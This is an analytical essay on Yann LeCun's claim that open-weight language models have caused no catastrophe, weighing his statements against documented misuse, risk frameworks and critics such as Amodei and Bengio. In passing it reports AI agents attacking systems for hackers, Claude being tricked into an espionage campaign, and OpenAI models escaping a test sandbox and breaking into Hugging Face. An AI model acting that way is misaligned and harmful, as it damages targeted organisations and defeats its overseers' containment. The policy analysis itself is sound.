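# Yann LeCun's argument that open-weight language models have caused no catastrophe

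## What LeCun has said about the record of open models

An open-weight language model is an AI system whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued since 2023 that the public has had such models for years without the mass harm that others predicted, and that governments therefore have no good reason to restrict them. Safety researchers reply that a clean record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. LeCun's public statements vary, and some go further than the claim that open models have caused no catastrophe.

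LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). At Meta he had a part in the release of Llama 2, the model on which much of the later argument depends. Meta had offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, LeCun said in 2026 that Meta's leaders then debated every week whether to release its successor openly. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for release, until Mark Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how" (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). Meta announced the release on 18 July 2023,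 when Google and OpenAI were keeping their models to themselves (Fortune, 2023).

So LeCun is defending the results of a decision he helped to make. He acknowledged in 2023 that working at Meta colours his opinion "to some extent". He has since left the company and has, if anything, taken a stronger position, so working there cannot fully explain his view.

### Open and closed models

LeCun and most journalists call models like Llama "open source", a loose term for open weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. This lets the developer watch for misuse, cut off a customer and change what the model refuses to do, none of which it can do with a copy on somebody else's computer.

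When people used a closed Microsoft model to make nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, Microsoft quickly fixed the problem. Princeton Engineering (2024) explained that no such fix is possible for an open model, because malicious users hold the model itself and can strip out its guardrails. The developer also cannot recall the copies. After the first Llama leaked, two US senators complained to Meta that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", and Meta could do nothing to change that. People argue about an open release before the evidence is in because evidence of harm would come too late to withdraw that model.

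LeCun sets no threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. A workable one is a single event that causes mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. By that measure, many small frauds are not a catastrophe, whatever the victims' total losses, and neither is widespread fake pornography, however cruel.

### The statements from 2022 to 2026

The argument is older than Llama. On 15 November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles, and withdrew it within days after scientists objected that it produced authoritative-looking nonsense. LeCun defended it on Twitter. In a post of 18 November, which The Next Web reproduced, he replied to a critic who, he said, had obviously not read the paper's section on toxicity and bias. In a letter written before ChatGPT existed, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*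 (2022), the computer scientist Andrew Ng summed up LeCun's larger point as being that people had worried others would misuse large language models, and this largely hadn't happened. Ng's paraphrase concerns language models in general, open or not.

A year later LeCun was still angry about the episode. He wrote that a "ravenous Twitter mob" had murdered Galactica by claiming that its errors would destroy scientific publishing. He also wrote that anyone releasing AI early should "be prepared to ignore ridiculous prophecies of doom from Twitter mobs". Both remarks appear in a copy of his posts stored on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

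Others had meanwhile reached a similar view of the record. According to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written after the first Llama leaked, slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years and, apart from one research study, there seemed to be no documented case of the malicious use that experts kept predicting.

LeCun's fullest statement dates from September 2023. The interviewer for TIME's *Yann LeCun* reminded him that a Stanford researcher had compared Meta's openness to handing out grenades in a grocery store. LeCun answered that open generative models had been around for several years and that we had "not seen a massive use of those things for the nefarious uses" people talk about. He named mass-produced disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of lethal pathogens, and called these James Bond villain scenarios. "Massive" is an important qualifier,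 since he did not deny that some people would misuse the models. He compared them with the printing press, which also served people of bad intent, but whose benefits were so great that "you might want to live with those risks". He also said there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems", a claim that does not cover future systems.

On 19 September 2023, LeCun told the US Senate's intelligence committee that sharing models was one way to make AI both safer and more widely available. He added that this "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open", according to the transcript that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In his next sentence he said that proprietary and open models both have a role, which sounds more like a remark about the market than about danger, so the qualification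 is weak evidence that he thought some models too dangerous to open.

That autumn he wrote about biological weapons on X, formerly Twitter. In a post copied on Hugging Face, he said that a language model might save somebody "a bit of time" over a search engine, but that the person would still have to do the hard laboratory work. Around the same time he welcomed the UK's new AI Safety Institute, saying the field was "in dire need of reliable data", so at least then he was treating the matter as one that measurement could settle.

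Around 17 November 2023, LeCun posted "No clear evidence so far" in answer to a question about whether anyone had ever got from a language model a harmful capability that did not consist of knowledge already freely available and clearly described on the open web. He called this "pretty much the most important question" about the short-term risks. His answer concerns whether models add anything new, not whether they have been used to cause harm, so a criminal's use of one to write ordinary phishing emails would not contradict it. In another post that month, he dismissed talk of an "imaginary but terrible, terrible catastrophic risk". He used "catastrophic" there to describe a danger that people feared, not the record to date.

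In January 2024, LeCun announced "a big bunch of nails in the coffin" of the idea that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. His post, which appears in another copy of his posts, Hugging Face's *Yann LeCun Tweets*, also referred to what had been happening since the release of Llama 2.

He explained the record in a second interview with TIME on 26 January 2024. Citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, he said that current systems do not make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons. He said they "can't invent new things" and regurgitate roughly what is in public data, "which means you can get it from Google". He added that "future systems are a different story".

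That last sentence is a limited concession. Earlier in the same interview, TIME asked whether Meta's policy of openness would remain right as its models grew more powerful and even approached human-level intelligence. "The first-order answer is yes," LeCun replied. He defends the release of current models by pointing to what they cannot do, but for future systems he argues that wide access keeps the well-intentioned ahead in a race ("my good AI against your bad AI").

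He has also argued for open models on grounds that do not depend on their record. In a post on X in the autumn of 2023, quoted by The Decoder, he warned that regulating open models would leave a handful of American and Chinese companies in control of AI platforms. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote. In early 2024 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power in proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in 2025, he said it showed open models catching up with closed ones, more than China catching up with the United States. That claim about capability also bears on safety, because the closer open models come to the frontier, the less relevant the record of their weaker predecessors becomes.

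LeCun was mildest on secrecy in his conversation with James Manyika, a Google executive. He allowed that one could "raise the threshold for making research public" for geopolitical or safety reasons, but said that the more secretive a country or company becomes, the more it slows itself down. He was talking about publishing research, which is not quite the same as releasing weights.

He was much harsher elsewhere in 2026. At VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of lobbying to make open source illegal. He said that language models spread knowledge but do not generate it, and that anyone who would block them as dangerous was "being a medieval obscurantist". In a June keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in New York, he addressed the fear that bad people would use AI for cyberattacks or for "getting a recipe for a bio-weapon". "I think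 those dangers are very widely overstated," he said, according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) also covered the event.

The latest statement is a post on X of 22 November 2026, in which LeCun shared a clip of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling Congress that a developer loses control of a model once it is released. The Chinese news site Guancha relayed the post in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) and credited a technology blog, CellCog, with tracing the clip to a Senate Judiciary Committee (2023) hearing of 25 July 2023, one week after the release of Llama 2. LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back in 2019 while Amodei was one of its research chiefs, and of aiming to have open models outlawed.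 He called this a new medieval obscurantism. His evidence is now how often the people who issue warnings have been wrong, rather than what people did with open models.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the statements make an argument that LeCun has not set out in one place:

1. Anyone has been able to download generative models for several years.
2. No catastrophe followed, and no mass misuse either.
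3. The reason is that the models mostly repeat information that is already public.
4. So the warnings are overstated, and governments should not restrict access.

The first step of the argument comes from the TIME interview of September 2023, and nobody disputes it. But Llama 2 was then about two months old, so the "several years" covered earlier and weaker models.

The main evidence for the second step is the same interview, with Ng's paraphrase and the "nails in the coffin" post as secondary evidence. None of these contains the phrase "no catastrophe", which is a summary of LeCun's position. The summary is easier to defend than his actual claim, that there has been "no massive use" for disinformation or cyberattacks. A critic could refute that claim by showing that many people had done modest damage with open models, whereas refuting "no catastrophe" requires one enormous event. Neither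 claim implies the other, however, because one person with one pathogen could cause a catastrophe without any mass misuse. The absence of widespread misuse is therefore not very reassuring about pathogens.

The third step has the most support in his own words, which include the search-engine post, "No clear evidence so far", the TIME interview of January 2024, and the speeches at VivaTech and the UN. He has also hedged it the most. In January 2024 he confined it to current systems. At the UN he said language models are good at "storing declarative knowledge and regurgitating it", but he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where "they can invent new things a little bit" because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Coding is the skill that matters for cyberattacks, one of the two dangers he had just called overstated. By his own account of what the models can do, his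 explanation for the clean record therefore covers bioweapon recipes fairly well but hacking poorly.

LeCun's UN speech and his attack on Amodei belong to the fourth step, which opposes only some kinds of regulation. "I am not anti-regulation," he wrote in the autumn of 2023, and he called it useful to regulate the deployment of products. He opposes regulating research and development, and any rule that would make open-source AI "illegal or difficult". This step does not rest only on the previous three. If a serious misuse of an open model came to light, LeCun could still say, as he said of the printing press, that the benefits are worth the risk, and that a world in which a few companies control everyone's information would be worse. But that would be a different argument, and it would require an estimate of how large the risk is.

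## Whether open-weight models have in fact caused no catastrophe

As of December 2026, no publicly documented incident in which investigators identified an open-weight model has caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. LeCun is right on that point. His broader 2023 claim that there had been no massive misuse of open generative models is wrong about sexual imagery and is becoming hard to defend for cyberattacks.

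### Attacks and tools with a known model

In the best-known early case, six Chinese researchers described a military chatbot called ChatBIT in June 2024. Their institutions included two under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. They built ChatBIT on Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions, according to a Reuters story in The Japan Times (2024). *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, published by The Decoder, noted that they trained it further on military dialogues but did not specify its exact uses. Meta's terms forbid military use, but enforcing them remains a challenge, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies. ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence will not stop an army from obtaining a model, but none of these reports connects it to an operation or to any damage,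 so it is poor evidence of harm.

The next case was a real attack. On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified phishing emails to government bodies that posed as messages from a ministry. The attachment contained malware called LAMEHUG, which sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands that the model returned (Security Affairs' *LameHug*). CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists it as the first known malware to query language models in this way. LAMEHUG was designed to steal information. The attackers had written the task descriptions in advance, so a competent programmer could probably have put the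 commands directly into the malware.

A hacker in Zhuhai, China, went further in 2026 and used a model from DeepSeek to choose targets and attack them. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attempts against more than 460 targets, some by the AI agent and some by hand. The agent's attempts all failed, but the hacker, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

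The largest claim is that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) attributed the claim to TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, and named three of the groups. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, and Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely DeepSeek".

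TeamT5 had scripts and logs to support this, but could not always tell which model the hackers had used. Some groups also used ChatGPT and Claude. A rise in attacks after hackers adopt AI does not show how much AI contributed, since a government can also order more attacks or hire more people. Even if open models caused the whole rise, the story describes many intrusions and no single disaster. TeamT5 had also recorded no incident with Kimi K3, a much stronger Chinese open-weight model, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. So this evidence comes mostly from cheaper and weaker models.

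### Misuse on a large scale

LeCun's 2023 statement covered "generative models", which include image generators as well as chatbots. The clearest evidence against it comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the foundation's analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

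These totals depend partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them, and the charity does not sort the totals by model. It bases its view of open models on what offenders tell one another. In *Harm without limits* (2026) it called open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders, who can retrain them and run them offline without moderation. On some forums, offenders ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and warn each other that a provider might trace them. One forum the analysts examined in December 2025 offered 202 custom models, including some that reproduce the likeness of known victims.

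Newer figures are consistent with this but are weaker evidence about open models. In the first half of 2026, children in Britain made 420 reports of sexual imagery of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*). "Faked" includes ordinary photo editing, and the foundation did not identify the tools used.

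The confirmed images are a small share of all the abuse material the charity deals with, which counts against calling the harm "massive", but the charity sees only part of what offenders make. In February 2024, close to the time of LeCun's statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people had used open models over the previous two years to create "vast amounts" of altered sexual images of others without their consent. So the claim was probably false as a general statement when LeCun made it.

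LeCun could reply that he was answering people who worried about disinformation, cyberattacks and pathogens, which were the examples he gave. That is a fair reading of the interview, but his answer still leaves out the misuse that already had the strongest evidence. If TeamT5 is right about the doubling, what he said about cyberattacks is also out of date.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose asking about marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already allow. Evidence that somebody used an open model for harm is therefore not enough to show that the model made the world more dangerous. LeCun's answer to a closely related question was "No clear evidence so far."

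Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The Zhuhai case is useful to examine because Unit 42 recovered so much of the hacker's material. The threat was one opportunistic person attacking machines on the open internet through publicly known flaws. That risk was already substantial, because anyone could download code for exploiting the flaws from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The hacker's successful intrusions used conventional methods, and the main defences, software updates and login requirements, were also ordinary.

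In one session in May 2026, DeepSeek's model saved a lot of labour but produced no successful break-ins. The agent looked for installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. When those attacks failed, it searched without further instructions for a more promising flaw and chose one in n8n, a program for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 exposed Chinese systems, checked roughly 40 of them and found three with vulnerable versions. The attack also needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent found none. Unit 42 estimated that the agent had done hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes.

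The comparison with closed models is less favourable to DeepSeek. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and the company disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it. DeepSeek's model had few such controls. But the hacker was using it through DeepSeek's own servers, so the company could in principle have monitored the activity and cut off access as OpenAI did. The immediate problem was a permissive provider, which could exist even if nobody could download the weights. Open weights matter here mainly because a hacker whom DeepSeek had banned could have run a copy elsewhere. LAMEHUG also relied on a hosted model, reaching Qwen through a service that Hugging Face operated.

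Ordinary defenses would have been enough against the addition. Updates and logins stop an AI agent as well as they stop a person, although a faster attacker leaves less time to install the updates. Unit 42 warned that the attack had only narrowly failed and that targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

Unit 42 does not know how many other machines the batch attacks reached, because the hacker had deleted a list of further targets. The hacker had also given Codex, OpenAI's closed coding tool, full access to the folders used for developing attacks. Unit 42 found a notable correlation between those folders and the successful campaigns, but it recovered no chat logs and could not verify what Codex had done. A closed model may have contributed more to the damage than the open one.

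So the marginal risk that open weights added in this case looks small. Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about automated searches for software flaws. At the time, they knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model for that purpose, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. But for non-consensual sexual images, they judged the marginal risk considerable and plausible defences hard to find. Although photo editing had long made such images possible, open models let people without much skill make them of a specific person on a phone or laptop, and the models' guardrails are easy to remove.

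"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checks seven earlier studies of misuse against its framework for assessing the risk that open models add, and finds the analysis incomplete in six. LeCun and his supporters can fairly take this to mean that the warnings lacked proof. But the missing analysis also prevents anyone from concluding that the added risk is low for all kinds of misuse, and completing it requires experiments as well as a list of incidents.

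### Why the record is incomplete

Unit 42 learned about the Zhuhai campaign because the hacker's AI agent, responding to a command, started a file server in the hacker's home directory and exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including target lists and session logs. Another security firm, CyCraft, discovered a Chinese company selling hacking software after finding thousands of its screenshots on a public shared drive. If a more careful attacker ran downloaded weights on a private machine, neither the model's developer nor a hosting company would have anything to inspect.

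Developers of closed models can detect misuse without relying on attackers' mistakes. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company attributed the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers with "high confidence" and said that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the work, according to SecureWorld (2025). The hackers had tricked the model into taking part. Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. A research index of malware reports tags the company's September 2026 misuse report with more than thirty numbered threat groups.

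After US senator Chris Murphy responded to the 2025 report by calling for tougher regulation, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open competitors (The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). Dario Amodei has since said that he "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

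LeCun has a reasonable point about incentives. Anthropic sells closed models, and a report of how much its model can do partly serves as advertising. But the report also admitted that hackers had got past Anthropic's safeguards, which is embarrassing and so an odd thing to invent. We cannot tell from Anthropic's motive whether the intrusions happened. The case also does not show that open models are worse, since the attackers succeeded in using a closed one. The case is relevant because Anthropic could see the misuse, stop it and count it.

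This difference distorts any comparison between the two kinds of model. If closed developers publish dozens of cases and open developers publish few, the reason may only be that closed developers have the logs. The distortion is greater if people with the most to hide prefer models that nobody monitors, as the offenders on the abuse forums do. The difference probably also affects which open-model cases are discovered. LAMEHUG and the Zhuhai agent both depended on hosted services, and an attack that ran entirely on the attacker's own computers would have been harder to link to a model.

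The 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents cannot show what people have done with open-weight models, because they involved closed models under their developer's control. In July, some of the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain such tests, and called the incidents "totally preventable" (Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He may be right about the cause. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to help investigate and contain the breach, according to ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*.

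The difficulty of detecting harm weakens the claim about catastrophe much less than the claim about misuse. Thousands of scams or fake images can go unnoticed, but an epidemic that killed thousands of people or a cyberattack that cost billions could not. However, investigators might well miss a model's role in such an event.

Attacks on infrastructure in the summer of 2026 show how an open-weight model could contribute to harm without the public knowing. In July hackers attacked more than 100 US water facilities, and a break-in shut down a British power plant for four days. News of the British shutdown emerged only in late August. The US cybersecurity agency warned that month that hackers were using AI-generated code against critical infrastructure, and experts thought it reasonably likely that one Iran-backed group was behind the attacks in both countries. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter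 summary of the reports mentioned no deaths and named no model. The public record does not show whether an open-weight model played a part in any of these attacks.

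## Whether a clean record says anything about stronger models

LeCun's best-known critics accept that the open models of 2023 posed little risk of catastrophe. They reply that the danger depends on what a model can do, so the safety of weak models is a poor guide to the safety of strong ones.

### The safety researchers' reply

Dario Amodei told a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, which LeCun attacked three years later, that "the risks are relatively limited" for the open models released so far. He said that, on a narrow reading, he was not sure he objected to them. But he was worried about where they were heading, which he called "a very dangerous path" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

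In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) based his expectation of rapid change on how fast the power of AI systems was growing. He measured that power by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of the chips, which doubled every one to two years; and the effectiveness of the algorithms, which doubled every year. Together these give growth of about 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times over three years. Nobody knows how much danger a thousandfold increase adds. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a safety record soon covers models much weaker than the ones people are about to release.

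Amodei's forecast concerned biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether models could supply the steps for making one that are missing from Google and textbooks. The models could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years they would fill in all of them, unless developers put guardrails in place. He added that bad actors could repurpose open models if powerful enough ones appeared. At the end of the hearing, he said that without restraints "we're gonna have a really bad time", and told the senators to aim at 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

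Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and testified beside Amodei, developed the argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024. He allowed that open release might be doing more good than harm to safety for now, because it let academics study the models, which were "apparently not yet powerful enough to be catastrophically dangerous". But he objected to people who talk "as though AI capabilities will just forever remain at the current level". He also thought that, with so much at stake, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. LeCun expects the evidence to come from those who want restrictions, and much of their disagreement is over who has the burden of proof.

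LeCun posted that the only reason people were "hyperventilating about AI risk" was the myth of a "hard take-off", in which humanity is doomed the minute somebody turns on a superintelligent system. In *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, the writer Robert Wright (2024) replied that many opponents of open release fear more ordinary disasters, such as a terrorist engineering a pathogen or somebody crashing the financial system. This is a fair criticism of the post but not of everything LeCun has said, since he had discussed bioweapons with TIME less than two months earlier. Wright described himself as agnostic about open models, but he wanted the debate to happen before the stronger ones came out, because "later could be too late".

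### What 3.8 years without a catastrophe can rule out

About 3.8 years have passed since the release of the first Llama. If open models cause catastrophes at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). This falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3, so the clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/3.8, or 0.79 a year, which is about one catastrophe every 15 months. That is weak reassurance. Ruling out a rate of one catastrophe per decade in the same way would take 30 clean years.

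The record can also be used to compare theories. Suppose somebody in early 2023 had given equal weight to four of them:

| Theory about open models | Probability of a clean record so far | Belief in 2023 | Belief now |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe a year on average | 0.02 | 25% | 1% |
| One every ten years on average | 0.68 | 25% | 25% |
| None until models pass a capability threshold that is still ahead | 1 | 25% | 37% |
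| None ever | 1 | 25% | 37% |

Anyone who expected a catastrophe every year was almost certainly wrong, as LeCun can fairly say. But the record is barely evidence against a rate of one per decade, which would still mean a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years. It also doesn't favor either the threshold theory or the theory that open models will always be safe. A clean record so far was certain under both, so the relative odds someone gave them in 2023 should be the same today. The record therefore cannot settle the dispute between Amodei and Bengio, who hold something like the threshold theory, and LeCun, who holds something like the other.

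Assuming a constant rate also favors LeCun's argument, because it treats all open models as one product. For a model that has been public for six months, the same calculation gives an upper bound of six catastrophes a year.

LeCun's supporters could count attempts at misuse instead of years. If people had tried to do serious harm with open models 10,000 times (an invented figure) without causing a catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe would be 3/10,000, or 0.03%, per attempt. This bound is much tighter, but it applies only to similar people using similar models. Most of the known misuse involves cheap models and people who want information or sexual images. We can learn very little from thousands of such cases about a biologist with a grudge and a much better model. Counting attempts also doesn't lower the yearly bound, which is still 0.79 catastrophes if attempts continue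 at the same pace.

What a clean record implies about stronger models depends largely on why it is clean. If the reason is that very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, that will still be true when the models improve. If the reason is that the models have been too weak to help, the protection will disappear as they get stronger. LeCun's own explanation is of the second kind. He told TIME that "current systems are really not that smart", and if so, that is a good reason not to extrapolate from them.

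In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggested a better explanation for LeCun's side, which is that the people most inclined to mass murder may not have the patience for months of work, even with an AI guiding them, and may not want a weapon that could infect them too. He called this the best objection to his own view and said he had rarely seen anyone raise it, but he still thought it "very flimsy protection". He argued that people with the skill to make a pathogen usually have careers and a lot to lose, and that a model that gives the skill to anyone would also give it to people with nothing to lose. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, shows that the motive exists. In Amodei's view, the cult did not use a contagious agent because it could not make one.

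### Failed warnings

LeCun's post of November 2026 argues from the track record of the people who issue warnings, which is a better argument than the mere absence of catastrophe. If a theory keeps predicting harm that does not come, we should believe it less each time. Suppose the theory gives each of three warnings an even chance of coming true, while the sceptics expect none of them to. If all three fail, the odds in favour of the theory fall by a factor of eight. A critic can add that no record could refute the claim that the threshold is always one model away.

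How much this counts against Amodei depends on what he and his colleagues predicted. LeCun starts with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei co-wrote, listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The list did not include weapons or mass casualties. OpenAI called its decision to hold the model back an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It first released a version 8% of the size, according to MIT Technology Review, and then larger ones over the following months.

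New Scientist called the fears about GPT-2 overblown the day after OpenAI announced the model, as Guancha recalled in its report on LeCun's post. Delaying the release did not keep the technology scarce for long, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. But one study that summer made the company more cautious. It found that 72% of one group of readers considered articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

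OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". The warning about GPT-2 itself therefore did not come true. But OpenAI had also predicted that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as they became more reliable, and that the problems of large models would grow. The hacking campaigns of 2025 and 2026 support that prediction, although in the best-documented ones hackers used models to write commands and choose targets, not to produce fake news.

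The GPT-2 episode is good evidence that a developer can overestimate the danger of a particular model, but poor evidence about catastrophes, because OpenAI had not predicted one. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes LeCun's charge that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" has always been about getting open models outlawed. The episode fits badly with that charge, because OpenAI published the weights when no evidence of misuse appeared, and Amodei was still working there.

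The 2023 forecast about biology is a fairer test, because Amodei named an ability and a date. He gave it two to three years, which meant between July 2025 and July 2026. No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known from that period, but he had forecast what models could do without guardrails, not that somebody would use them. In January 2026 he reported that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide somebody with a science degree but no training in biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. In June, 35 months after his testimony, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" the risks to cybersecurity.

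By his own account, the danger he had forecast was close but had not clearly arrived near the end of the period. He seems to have been right about the direction and somewhat early about the date, though the measurements come from his own company, which has an interest in the answer. His blunter warning of "a really bad time" has proved less accurate. Anthropic added a filter in mid-2025 that blocks answers about bioweapons, so its models did not meet the forecast's condition that there be no guardrails. An open model of the same ability would meet it, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a filter.

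The complaint that nobody can refute a threshold theory is therefore only partly right. If Amodei is still writing in 2029 that biological risks may soon follow, LeCun will have a strong case against his version. But Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, which is reasonable but means that a few more years without one would not refute him. He in turn accuses the sceptics of changing their argument. He says they claimed in 2023 that everything a model knew about bioweapons was on Google, and when that became untenable, they said that models could not help anybody obtain a weapon. Measuring what people can do with a model's help is a better way to settle the dispute than waiting for an attack.

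### Whether language models are limited by design

LeCun has another reason to think that language models may never reach the threshold. Besides holding that they mostly repeat public text, he believes that they do not understand the physical world and that making them larger will not change this. If he is right, they could keep improving on exams for years without becoming much more dangerous.

For biology this misses part of the worry. Amodei mainly fears that a model will guide an ordinary person through a long and difficult process and help when something goes wrong, much as technical support helps people who don't understand their computers. He is less worried that it will invent a new weapon. Giving such guidance requires little originality. In his 2026 speech at the UN, LeCun said that the models are very good at bringing out stored knowledge "at the right time", according to the transcript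 published by Belshaw, and this is most of what technical support does. His stronger point is that somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Experiments can test how much written advice helps with that.

LeCun's argument is weaker for cyberattacks because he makes an exception for coding, where a computer can check the model's answers. Much of hacking can be checked this way too, since an attacker can run code against a copy of the target and see at once whether it gets in. He concedes that models invent "a little bit" in such fields, but that already looks like an understatement. Amodei wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity". Mythos is closed, but LeCun's claim is about how language models work, and open models work the same way.

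LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This is a sensible answer to somebody who fears that machines will rebel, but it is not reassuring about misuse. A criminal would want an agent that can break into a company and does as it is told, and a criminal running an open model has no reason to build a sandbox.

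### "My good AI against your bad AI"

If strong models turn out to be dangerous, LeCun expects defenders to have them too. TIME asked him in 2024 what would happen if attacking proved easier than defending. He said the best strategy was to open the technology as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". Smarter, good AIs would then take down the bad ones, as the police or an army would. The interviewer objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, and then that guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI. The comparison weakens his case for open models, because it concedes that giving the public access to weapons is dangerous even when the police are armed too.

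The argument also doesn't explain why attackers would trail defenders. An open release gives both the same model on the same day, so defenders stay ahead only if they have some other advantage. That advantage is more plausibly numbers and money than a better private model, because LeCun wants the best models to be open. Far more people are trying to protect computers than to break into them, and they can afford to run more copies of the model.

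Defence may be enough in software, because a company can search its own code for flaws before an attacker finds them, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model to investigate its own breach is a small example in LeCun's favour. Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI-led attacks to become a serious threat to computers everywhere, but sees some hope that defence could keep up, or even move ahead, if people invest in it.

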